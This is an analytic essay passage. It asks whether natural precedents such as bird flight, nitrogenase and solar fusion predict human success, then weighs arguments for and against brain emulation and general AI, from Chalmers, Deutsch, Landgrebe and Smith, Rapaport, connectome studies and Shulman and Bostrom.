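An earlier version of AI Impacts' comparison, *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?*, did not include the Zephyr, a solar-powered drone. In that version, the albatross was two to eight times as efficient on the first measure as the Boeing, the best of the machines. A post about the project, *flights of wonder*, said that "Evolution mostly won". In October 2022 the group added the Zephyr, which reversed the result on the first measure.

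That reversal deserves some suspicion. For steady level flight in still air, the first measure has a simple formula:

*weight × distance ÷ energy = (lift ÷ drag) × propulsive efficiency ÷ g*

Here "weight" means mass in kilograms and *g* is 9.8 m/s². A large airliner has a lift-to-drag ratio of about 17 and turns perhaps 35 percent of its fuel energy into thrust, which gives a score of 0.6, close to what AI Impacts found. The Zephyr's score would require a lift-to-drag ratio of about 1,100 even with perfect motors, while the best sailplanes reach about 70. This is probably because the scoring leaves out energy collected in flight, from sunlight for the Zephyr and from wind for the albatross. On the second measure the butterfly still beats the Zephyr by a factor of about 200, but it weighs roughly half a gram and the Zephyr weighs 75 kg.

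AI Impacts calls its results weak evidence, because it compared only a few examples and neither evolution nor engineers optimized purely for these measures. The Wright Flyer's figures are more informative, because the plane changed history despite being about 50 times less efficient than an albatross on the first measure. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has since used birds and planes in an argument about when to expect advanced AI.

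### Nitrogen fixation

Nitrogen makes up 78 percent of the air, but plants cannot use it until something splits the strong triple bond between its two atoms and turns it into a compound such as ammonia. Certain bacteria, many of them living in the roots of beans and clover, do this with an enzyme called nitrogenase, which works at the temperature and pressure of ordinary soil. In the 1880s the German scientists Hermann Hellriegel and Hermann Wilfarth established what the root bacteria do. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the world's wheat harvest would soon outgrow the supply of nitrate from Chilean mines, and urged chemists to make fertiliser from the air.

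The method that succeeded shares almost nothing with the enzyme except its product. Fritz Haber combined nitrogen directly with hydrogen:

*N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃*

This reaction releases heat, so it favours ammonia when the gases are cold, but cold gases react far too slowly. Heating them speeds up the reaction but also breaks more of the ammonia apart. At 500 °C and ordinary pressure, the mixture settles at about 0.1 percent ammonia. Higher pressure raises the yield because the reaction turns four molecules of gas into two, and at 200 atmospheres the share rises to about 18 percent. An iron catalyst makes the reaction fast enough to be useful. The plant then cools the gas, draws off the ammonia as a liquid and sends the remaining gas back through the reactor.

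Haber demonstrated the process in 1909, and Carl Bosch of the chemical company BASF scaled it up for a factory that opened at Oppau, Germany, in 1913. Bosch's colleague Alwin Mittasch found the iron catalyst by testing thousands of materials. None of them knew how nitrogenase worked, and biochemists did not determine its structure until the 1990s. Factories now make about 180 million tonnes of ammonia a year, and by common estimates about half of humanity eats food grown with it.

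Lightning also fixes nitrogen, and two Norwegians, Kristian Birkeland and Sam Eyde, copied it. From 1905 their factory passed air through an electric arc, which joined nitrogen to oxygen. The process worked, but it used so much electricity that it was economical only near very cheap hydroelectric power. Haber's process, which has no natural counterpart, gradually replaced the arc process.

Chemists are still trying to imitate the enzyme. In 2003 Dmitry Yandulov and Richard Schrock, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made ammonia from nitrogen at room temperature and pressure with a molybdenum catalyst, but each molybdenum atom yielded only about eight molecules of ammonia. Later catalysts have lasted far longer, but they have not replaced the factories. The enzyme itself uses a lot of energy despite working under gentle conditions, consuming at least 16 molecules of ATP, the fuel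 that cells run on, for each molecule of nitrogen.

"Copying or co-opting" therefore covers very different achievements. Farmers co-opted nitrogenase by growing beans and clover to restore their fields, long before anyone knew about bacteria. Nobody has copied the enzyme well enough to compete with a factory. Haber and Bosch neither copied nor co-opted it, yet people usually mean their process when they say that humans learned to fix nitrogen.

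### Fusion

In 1920 the British astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested that the stars shine by turning hydrogen into helium. He added that if stars freely use this energy, the dream of controlling it seems a little closer. Part of this argument from nature has held up well. Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge fused nuclei of heavy hydrogen in 1934, and the United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952. A power plant has taken much longer, and the way the Sun works helps to explain why.

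Nuclei carry positive charges and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at great speed, which requires an extremely hot gas. A hot gas expands and cools unless something holds it together. In the Sun, the weight of the outer layers confines the gas, squeezing the centre to about 150 times the density of water at a temperature of about 15 million °C. Nobody can build a reactor on Earth that works this way, because an object needs about 80 times the mass of Jupiter for its gravity to sustain the fusion of ordinary hydrogen.

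Even with this advantage, the Sun's core produces very little power for its size, about 280 watts per cubic metre at the centre. A resting human body produces about five times as much heat per cubic metre. Protons fuse so rarely that an average one in the core lasts billions of years before fusing, and the Sun is bright only because it is enormous. To produce a gigawatt of heat, a power plant would need a block of solar core about 150 metres on each side, weighing more than 500 million tonnes.

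A useful reactor therefore needs a much higher power density than the Sun. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse far more readily, and heat them to around 150 million °C. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, should produce 500 megawatts in about 840 cubic metres of plasma, roughly 2,000 times the power density of the Sun's core. Magnets must hold this plasma away from the walls, and it tends to leak heat through turbulence. The Sun burns a different fuel and has no magnetic vessel, so its existence shows that nuclei can fuse and release energy, but a power plant needs more than that.

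Fusion experiments up to 2025 made progress on separate parts of the problem. At the National Ignition Facility in California, lasers crush a small capsule of fuel. On 5 December 2022, a shot released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, the first time a controlled fusion experiment gave out more energy than reached the target. On 7 April 2025, the facility raised the yield to 8.6 megajoules from about 2.1. But the lasers draw around 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so the facility still used far more energy than it produced.

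Magnetic machines hold a plasma for longer. In October 2023 the Joint European Torus in England released 69 megajoules in about five seconds, less than the energy used to heat the plasma. On 12 February 2025 the French machine WEST held a plasma for 1,337 seconds, but it used ordinary hydrogen, so it produced no useful fusion power. In 2024 ITER's managers said they expected to start running it on deuterium and tritium in 2039. Several private companies have promised electricity from fusion sooner.

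Fusion does not refute Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption, because they allow "the next few millennia" for what they have in mind. A fusion plant that opened in 2500 would still fit the assumption, so investors and others planning for this century can learn very little from it.

### What decided the outcomes

Flight was the most favourable case because it depends on air, which is available to everyone and pushes up on a wooden wing just as it does on a feathered one. Nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, works under conditions that any chemist can supply, but its active part depends on a large protein that oxygen destroys, and living cells build and protect it far better than a chemist can. Fusion in the Sun depends on the Sun's gravity, which cannot be reproduced on Earth.

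A missing condition matters less when another route exists. Haber and Bosch did not need the enzyme because nitrogen also reacts under heat and pressure, and steelmakers in 1910 could build the equipment, though with difficulty. Magnets and lasers are other routes to fusion, and the hydrogen bomb showed that fusion can release large amounts of energy on Earth. But a natural example does not show whether an easy alternative exists, so nobody in 1900 could have learned from a clover root that hot iron could replace the enzyme.

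How soon an imperfect version became useful also mattered. The Wrights learned from glider flights of a few seconds how to control the next glider, and armies wanted aeroplanes even when they were slow and dangerous. The owners of an early ammonia plant could sell whatever it made. A fusion reactor that uses more electricity than it produces makes almost nothing that can be sold, so governments have had to pay for most of the work over some 70 years. Such a technology can take a very long time to arrive even if each experiment improves on the last. A brain emulation might have the same problem if it were useless until nearly complete.

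None of these conditions was easy to judge beforehand. Newcomb believed that the material for a flying machine did not yet exist, and in 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion energy within two decades. Both knew their physics, but Newcomb overestimated how hard the engineering would be and Bhabha underestimated it.

### The cases people leave out

Three cases are too few to give a success rate, and longer lists are biased because people remember the successes. Many lists of inventions from nature include aircraft and Velcro, which a Swiss engineer modelled on burrs. They rarely include regrowing a lost limb, as a salamander does, or making fuel from sunlight, water and carbon dioxide at a price that competes with oil, though every leaf stores energy this way. Both goals are unfinished rather than failed, as flight was in 1902, so any count of successes depends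 on the year in which someone makes it.

Newcomb complained about people who answered every objection with "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". In his view, past wonders were poor evidence about one that people had sought for ages and never found. He pointed out that a wise person in 1801, asked to imagine the coming century, would probably have described flying machines and missed the steamship, railway, telegraph and telephone. His criticism was fair, but it still led him to the wrong answer about flight, because a long record of failure was also weak evidence once engines had improved. The Wrights' glider tests in 1902 were better evidence than either past wonders or past failures.

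The inventions that Newcomb listed raise a further difficulty, because people have often succeeded without a natural model. No animal rolls on wheels and axles, and people built carts long before they knew about the rotary motors of bacteria. No known organism communicates by radio. If people reach goals without a natural example as often as goals with one, then the example adds nothing to the chance of success beyond showing that the goal is possible. A fair comparison would exclude perpetual motion and other goals that physics forbids, because a goal with a natural example is already known to be possible.

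Nobody appears to have compiled a systematic dataset for this comparison. AI Impacts measured how well particular machines perform, not how often people succeed in building them. AskNature, the Biomimicry Institute's online catalogue, lists natural mechanisms and products based on them to inspire designers, but it does not track failed attempts. A proper dataset would start with a list of natural abilities chosen without regard to whether people had managed to reproduce them. For each ability, researchers would record when people first seriously tried to reproduce it, how much they spent, whether they copied, co-opted or replaced the natural method, and when a useful version appeared, if one did. They would also have to decide how finely to divide the abilities, because "flight" could count as one success or several, depending on whether hovering like a hummingbird and flying at the size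 of a gnat are counted separately.

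## From the brain to the computer

Engineers achieved flight and made fertiliser by finding substitutes for nature's methods. Most futurists have the digital computer in mind as a substitute for the brain, but it is made of different material and works differently. Chalmers argues that, despite these differences, people will be able to simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Deutsch argues from physics that a universal computer can imitate any physical object, and therefore a brain. Landgrebe and Smith agree with both that the brain is physical, but conclude that general AI is impossible.

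### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers counts an artificial system as AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he means within centuries. His argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something stops people from using that capacity.

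He uses "machine" to mean a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body appears to fit this description, and he sees no reason to exempt the brain. The definition is broad enough to cover kidneys as well as clocks, so the premise means little more than that the brain is physical.

He defends the premise about capacity in two ways. In theory, he says, a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and a close enough simulation would emulate any machine made up of them. In practice, scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, and he sees no limit to their progress.

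The theoretical defence concerns what a computer could do with a complete description of a brain, not whether people can obtain the description or afford the computer. The largest simulations of molecular motion track trillions of atoms for a tiny fraction of a second, and a brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms. Researchers who hope to emulate brains therefore plan to model far fewer parts: about 86 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. But Chalmers's appeal to physics does not support this simpler model, because no law guarantees that neurons and synapses alone capture everything that intelligence needs. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether they do.

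The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object to the remaining premise, that an emulated brain would be AI. They argue that a perfect imitation of a brain's behaviour might still have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence only by a system's physical outputs. He points out that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. Measured this way, the premise is almost true by definition, because he defines emulation as reproducing approximate patterns of behaviour. Nearly all the uncertainty in the argument is therefore about whether people will acquire the capacity to emulate a brain.

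Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, argued that no computer could emulate human thought because people do not think by following symbolic rules. Chalmers answers that a machine need not follow such rules either and could instead use networks of simple connected units. His answer looks stronger now that the leading AI systems are networks of this kind.

### Deutsch and the universality of computation

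In 1936 the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed a limit on what anyone can calculate. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. The Church-Turing thesis holds that such a machine can compute anything a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. A single universal machine can do the work of all such machines, because it can read any other machine's rule table from its tape and follow it.

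The Church-Turing thesis is about procedures, not physical systems such as brains or rivers. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, turned it into a claim about physics. His principle is that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. The simulation is perfect if, with the right program, no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the system, even statistically. He also requires the computer to work by finite means, so that only a finite part of it changes at each step and its rules can be written down in full.

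Turing's machine does not satisfy this principle if classical physics is true. A classical pendulum can hang at any of a continuous range of angles, and most of those angles have endless digits that no finite input can record. A Turing machine can therefore only approximate the pendulum. Deutsch described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could perfectly simulate every real finite system, as far as anyone then knew. It would do some tasks faster than Turing's machine but compute exactly the same functions of whole numbers. This matters for AI because an ordinary computer could therefore also approximate a quantum system as closely as anyone liked, although it might take an extremely long time.

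Deutsch has described this result with varying certainty. The essay published by the Oxford Martin School treats universality as a deep property of the laws of physics. A LessWrong post, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, quotes him as writing that universality was a guess until the 1980s, "when I proved it". His 1985 paper more cautiously treats the principle as empirical, like the conservation of energy. Experiments can refute such a principle only indirectly, by confirming a theory that conflicts with it. Quanta Magazine (2015) describes a revised principle that requires the quantum computer to work efficiently but only to approximate the system. It reports that nobody had deduced this version from the laws of physics, partly because physicists do not know all the laws. Without a theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity, they cannot be sure that a computer could simulate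 an evaporating black hole.

That gap probably matters little for brains, where gravity between the parts is negligible and the chemistry obeys well-tested laws. Penrose disagrees. His argument begins with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argues that a mathematician can see that such a statement is true, so she cannot be following the system's rules. The usual reply is that she can see this only if she knows the system is consistent, and nobody could know that about a set of rules as complicated as her own brain.

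Most logicians and philosophers who have examined the argument reject it. Penrose's argument also requires new physics, because known quantum processes cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that gravity makes quantum states collapse inside microtubules, the tiny tubes that stiffen cells. Some experiments have found hints of quantum effects in microtubules, but none has shown a brain doing something that no computer could do.

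#### "Given the right knowledge"

Universality makes a simulated brain possible in principle. Deutsch adds a claim that seems to extend the argument much further, to what people can build. In a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, he says that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable "given the right knowledge". Sivers, in *The Beginning of Infinity*, records how Deutsch applies this to fusion. Physicists are confident that no law forbids a simple fusion reactor, so building one can only be "a matter of knowing how". Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, proposes to express all of fundamental physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not.

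Deutsch argues that any transformation the laws of nature allow can be achieved with enough knowledge. If no amount of knowledge would ever let anyone carry out a certain transformation, that would be a regularity in nature. He thinks the laws of nature explain every regularity, so they would have to forbid that transformation.

Even if this is right, the division into two classes does not show which class a particular project belongs to. The passage Eliason quotes is about transformations performed "in a given time with given resources", and whether a transformation is possible can depend on the time and resources. Physics may permit people to emulate a brain on a computer of unlimited size but not on any machine they could afford to run.

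It also does not show that anyone will acquire the knowledge. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Horgan quotes Deutsch as saying that only the laws of physics put insurmountable limits on creating knowledge. People might still take a thousand years to create a particular piece of knowledge, or lose interest. For general AI, Deutsch thinks the missing knowledge is an explanation of creativity. Deutsch (2019) argues that a learner must guess the purpose of an action before imitating it. Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, can choose among existing guesses but cannot produce a new one. If he is right, a faster computer will not provide the missing explanation.

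### Landgrebe and Smith on models that cannot be obtained

Landgrebe and Smith challenge the step from what a computer could simulate to what people can find out. They reason that a computer runs algorithms and that an algorithm implements a mathematical model, so if nobody can construct an adequate model of human intelligence, no amount of computing power will reproduce it.

They divide systems into logic systems, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations, and complex systems. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings and responds differently in different contexts, and its set of possible states can change. They count organisms and nearly everything else in nature as complex systems. They accept that people can make partial models of such systems, and describe a large language model as a computable model of mostly correct syntax. But they maintain that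 mathematics cannot model the behaviour of the whole brain.

The formal part of their case rests on ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly speaking, if

*the average over a long time in one history = the average over all possible histories*

Water in an undisturbed bottle is their everyday example. Given enough time, each molecule visits every part of the bottle equally, so following one molecule gives the same averages as looking at all of them at once. This no longer holds if someone heats or shakes the bottle.

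Peters's gamble shows how far the two averages can diverge. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. After 100 rounds, the average over all players is about 130 times the original stake. The typical player, who has won 50 rounds and lost 50, has about half a percent of the stake left. Only about 14 percent of players are ahead, and a few enormous winners account for the high average.

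The gamble illustrates non-ergodicity well, but it is a poor example of something machines cannot learn. Anyone who watched a few hundred rounds could work out the two multipliers and their odds, then calculate how both the average player and the typical player would fare. The difficulty also disappears if one studies the logarithm of each round's multiplier instead of wealth, because that logarithm has the same average over time as it does over players. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, in which they think no such regularity exists. They therefore need evidence beyond non-ergodicity that human behaviour lacks regularities of this kind.

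They connect the idea to AI through the way that machines learn. Training reduces a model's average error on past examples:

*training error = (error on example 1 + … + error on example n) ÷ n*

This figure reliably predicts future errors only if future cases resemble the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that in a non-ergodic world, some never do. Human brains cope with such cases "without any preparation", an ability Landgrebe and Smith call intelligence.

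But evolution shaped brains over hundreds of millions of years, and each person then learns for decades, entirely from past situations. If brains can then cope with new situations, past experience can prepare a physical system for novelty. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a brain does not work by computing a mathematical model. The question would then be whether a computer can approximate whatever the brain does instead, which Deutsch's principle addresses.

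An earlier version of their argument made a prediction that is easier to check. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that general AI requires the ability to converse, and that no machine could master conversation. They listed three obstacles they considered insurmountable: human dialogue does not fit any known type of mathematical model, it varies too much for any collection of training data to cover, and much of its meaning is never put into words. Within a few years, language models were holding long conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that these models have not mastered dialogue "in its full generality", and they now dispute the test scores that developers cite. But the obstacles were clearly less serious than they had supposed, especially the shortage of data.

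#### Their reply to Deutsch

The October 2026 essay by Landgrebe and Smith contains their fullest answer to the argument from universality. They first restate the argument in the language of quantum mechanics. The brain is a finite physical system, and the state of an isolated quantum system changes over a time *t* according to the operator

*U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)*

where *H*, the Hamiltonian, describes the energy of the system and the interactions of its parts, and *ħ* is a constant of nature. By Deutsch's principle a universal quantum computer can simulate this change to any precision, so nothing in principle prevents it from simulating a brain.

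They reply that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, and they are right, as Deutsch's own 1985 paper supports. But they also claim that modern physics does not support the principle because its models suit only artificial or highly idealised settings, which is too strong. Chemists use quantum mechanics to calculate the properties of real molecules, including some that nobody had yet made, and these successes would be surprising if the theory applied only to idealisations.

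Their central reply is that the argument takes the Hamiltonian and the starting state as given, when nobody could obtain either for a brain and its surroundings. This is a convincing objection to simulating the whole brain particle by particle. It is a much weaker objection to emulating neurons and synapses, which would deliberately leave out almost all of that detail.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and could not predict an open environment. This is their weakest reply. People cannot predict an open environment either, and they cope by noticing what happens and responding to it. An emulation with cameras and microphones could do the same.

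### What a machine has to match

Smith and his co-author assume in their book that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, disagrees. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) argues that the aim is to make something functionally equivalent to a brain, not to recreate one.

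Rapaport distinguishes two ways one system can imitate another. A system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, by any method. It emulates the other if it also uses the same procedure, perhaps down to the way it stores information. A pocket calculator simulates a child doing long multiplication, but it emulates her only if it carries the digits as she does. This is a stricter use of "emulate" than Chalmers's. Rapaport thinks simulation is enough for many AI researchers, if not most.

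He also asks whose brain the perfect model would represent. There is no generic human brain, and people differ widely in what they can do. His colleague Stuart Shapiro observed that human-level intelligence is therefore a range, and that a machine only has to fall within it. Landgrebe and Smith complain that inadequate models lead to failures, such as giving a routine answer to an urgent cry for help or missing a pun. Rapaport replies that people under pressure also respond badly in emergencies, and many of them miss puns. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, whereas Rapaport would compare the number of serious accidents with the number that human drivers cause.

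An incomplete model may even be an advantage. Every model ignores most of the world, and a system that ignored nothing would have too much information to act. Rapaport borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which a balloonist needs only the temperature and pressure of the hot air and would be distracted by the position of every atom. People also act on partial knowledge of their surroundings, so Rapaport sees no reason why a machine should need more.

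His other main criticism is that the book does not justify the word "impossible". Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by showing that assuming such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no proof of that kind in the book, which shows at most that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems completely. The book's stronger claim, that nobody ever will, rests partly on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that mathematics would undergo the necessary revolution. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

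These criticisms defeat the claim that general AI is mathematically impossible, but they do not show that it is achievable in practice. Landgrebe and Smith can also reply that even functional equivalence requires a model of which responses are adequate in which situations. Rapaport's best answer is that nobody has to write this model down. He takes up Turing's suggestion that people might raise a machine from "childhood" in human society, and asks why a computer could not learn as children do. He doubts that statistical learning from large collections of text will be enough, and expects that researchers will have to combine it with explicit reasoning.

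### Chaos and the double pendulum

The double pendulum is a stricter test of the same idea. Suppose the error in a simulated double pendulum grows tenfold every second. If the simulation starts with an error of a millionth of a degree, it will be wrong by a whole degree after six seconds. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would postpone this by only three seconds. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith make a similar complaint about models of complex systems. Rapaport quotes them as saying that the results "will deviate exponentially from reality". He takes this to mean that the calculation would take too long, but the words read more naturally as a description of chaos.

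As with the pendulum, losing track of a particular brain matters only if intelligence depends on the exact course of events in that brain. Brains do seem to amplify small disturbances. Michael London and colleagues reported in 2010 that one extra spike (electrical pulse) from a single neuron in a rat's cortex led to about 28 extra spikes in the neurons connected to it, which would in turn produce others.

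The same finding counts against the objection. Many synapses fail to pass on most of the signals that reach them, so brains constantly undergo disturbances of this size, yet people can still complete a train of thought. London and his colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire and much less on the precise timing of each spike. An emulation can therefore tolerate random errors as large as the brain's own noise, even though it will soon diverge from the brain it copied. The original brain would diverge just as quickly from its own past behaviour if someone could restart it from the same state.

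Systematic errors are more dangerous. If a programmer sets gravity 10 percent too low, a simulated pendulum will swing too slowly for as long as it runs. Similarly, an emulation that strengthens its synapses slightly too much each time it learns might work well for an hour and break down after a month. Chaos does not rule out emulation, but an emulation needs approximately correct rules for how its neurons behave and change. Finding those rules has proved difficult even for very small animals.

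### Worms, flies and mice

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and the usual laboratory form has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues in Cambridge published a wiring diagram of its whole nervous system. They cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced each neuron from one photograph to the next by hand. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and several hundred direct electrical connections. Nobody has emulated the worm in the decades since, which suggests that an emulation needs more than a wiring diagram.

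Forty years later, simulations reproduce only part of what the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, has built a detailed model of the worm's body, which crawls when programmers supply the rhythm for its muscles. In 2024 researchers in Beijing published BAAIWorm, which joins a simulated body to detailed models of 136 of the worm's neurons. They adjusted the strengths of the connections until the neurons' activity rose and fell together as it does in real worms. The simulated worm then wriggled towards food in a zigzag, as real ones do. Real worms also lay eggs, find mates, and learn to avoid the smell of bacteria that made them ill.

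The diagram shows which neurons touch but leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton measured some of this directly. They used light to stimulate neurons one at a time in living worms and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from what one would expect from the wiring diagram. One reason is that a neuron can also release signalling molecules, which drift through the body and affect neurons it doesn't touch.

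A much larger diagram followed in October 2024, when the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and scientists and volunteers corrected its mistakes. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the diagram into a simulation with simple neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs, which fade over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The team set the strength of each connection by counting synapses, and predicted from the photographs whether it would excite or inhibit the next neuron. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that a fly uses to start feeding.

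This result is surprisingly good given what Shiu's group left out, and it suggests that researchers can learn more from the wiring of some circuits than they had feared after studying the worm. But feeding and grooming are short, fairly fixed reactions. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, who also published in 2024, had to fill in more of the missing information to model the fly's visual system. They knew how the neurons were connected but not how each of them behaved, so they found the unknown values by training the network to detect movement. The trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier experiments. Knowing the task can therefore replace some of the missing measurements, at least in a part of the brain whose task is well understood.

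In March 2026 the American company Eon Systems connected a brain model based on Shiu's to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The demonstration was only a partial digital fly, although it looked complete. Signals from a small number of neurons in the brain model selected and steered the movements, while separate software calculated how to move the legs. The model fly also did not learn, which real flies do readily.

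Work on mammals has produced impressive but partial results. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly a five-hundredth of its brain. The map contains about half a billion synapses and came with recordings of tens of thousands of the neurons while the mouse watched films. In November 2025 American and Japanese researchers used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex of almost 10 million neurons. Each simulated second took about half a minute to compute. Computers can now run a model of this size, but nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex, so the researchers had to generate most of the connections from statistics.

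The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, updates a 2008 roadmap that Chalmers cites. It assesses the field by how well researchers can record the activity of neurons, map their connections and run models of them. Mapping has advanced from the worm's diagram to the fly's, which contains about 460 times as many neurons, but a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. Recording is harder to scale up, because light penetrates only a short way into living tissue and electrodes reach few neurons at once. To combine the two kinds of data, researchers at Google, Harvard and the Janelia campus in Virginia recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and are now mapping the connections in the same fish.

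Chalmers allowed centuries for people to become able to emulate a brain, so forty years of partial success with a worm do not refute him. But they count against his remark that progress in simulating biological machines shows no sign of a limit, because knowledge of how neurons behave has grown far more slowly than knowledge of how they connect. This gap matters most for learning, because a scan records the state of a brain's synapses at one moment but not the rules by which they change. Without those rules, an emulated mathematician might finish a proof she already knew but could not remember a new one.

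## What evolution shows about the difficulty of making a mind

Emulating a brain requires knowing how its neurons behave and change, but evolution produced brains without any such knowledge. Some futurists infer that engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce a mind too. Moravec argued this way in 1976, comparing the existing examples of intelligence to the birds, bats and insects that flew before people did. He wrote that these examples should give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order".

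*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines in detail the two premises of Chalmers's version of the argument. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, without miracles. The second is that if evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. This goes further than using the brain as a counterexample, because the origin of brains might also show that a workable design is not too hard to find, which would make it more likely that human methods can find one.

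The argument has two versions. In one, engineers would imitate evolution by running genetic algorithms, programs that make varied copies of candidate solutions and keep the best. This requires computers fast enough to repeat the relevant part of natural selection on a human timescale. Shulman and Bostrom doubt such computers will exist soon, unless engineers can make the search vastly more efficient. In the other, engineers may use any method, and evolution's success shows only that the problem is not extremely difficult.

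Engineers do have some advantages over evolution. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals to reproduce, and greater intelligence often hinders this more than it helps. A better brain may use more energy or take longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young gains little from being able to learn. Much of evolution also had little to do with intelligence, such as the continual adaptation of immune systems and parasites to each other. Engineers could select for problem-solving alone, set their candidates steadily harder tests and stop trying changes that always fail. But evolution tested organisms in the physical world, which engineers would have to simulate or replace with something simpler.

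The history of life does not show how good AI researchers are, however, so confidence in them needs separate evidence. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone with enough confidence in the researchers would not need the evolutionary argument, because she would expect them to solve even a problem that blind evolution could hardly ever solve.

### Why every observer sees success

Both versions assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. Evolution's success on Earth, the only planet known to have life, does not show this, and Shulman and Bostrom use two scenarios to explain why. In "Non-hard Intelligence", small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce minds like ours. In "Hard Intelligence", only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces such minds. In both scenarios, everyone who asks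 whether evolution needed luck lives on a planet where it succeeded. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can find themselves only in places where observers exist.

A small calculation shows how much the effect can hide. Suppose that intelligence requires three steps in a fixed order. Each step has a constant chance of happening once the previous one is complete, and takes 10 billion years on average. The planet stays habitable for 5 billion years. In that time, an event that happens once every 10 billion years on average happens 0.5 times on average, and the planet succeeds if it happens at least three times. The probability of success is

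*1 − e^(−0.5)(1 + 0.5 + 0.125) ≈ 0.014*

where the terms in brackets correspond to no events, one event and two events. About 1.4 percent of planets therefore succeed. If each step took 100 billion years on average, the share would fall to about one in 50,000.

All observers would live on the successful planets, so they would all find that the three steps had been completed, each in about 1.2 billion years on average. An observer who assumed that her planet was typical would underestimate the true average time per step by a factor of about eight in the first case and about 80 in the second, and she could not tell from her planet's history which case she was in.

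### Reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether your existence is evidence that observers are common. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten.

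Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, a group you have to choose, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. A number from 1 to 10 is certain if the coin landed heads but has only a 1 percent chance if it landed tails, so once you see such a number, the probability of heads rises to 100/101.

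The self-indication assumption adds that, other things being equal, you should take your existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you see your number, you should therefore think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Seeing a low number then exactly cancels this advantage, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

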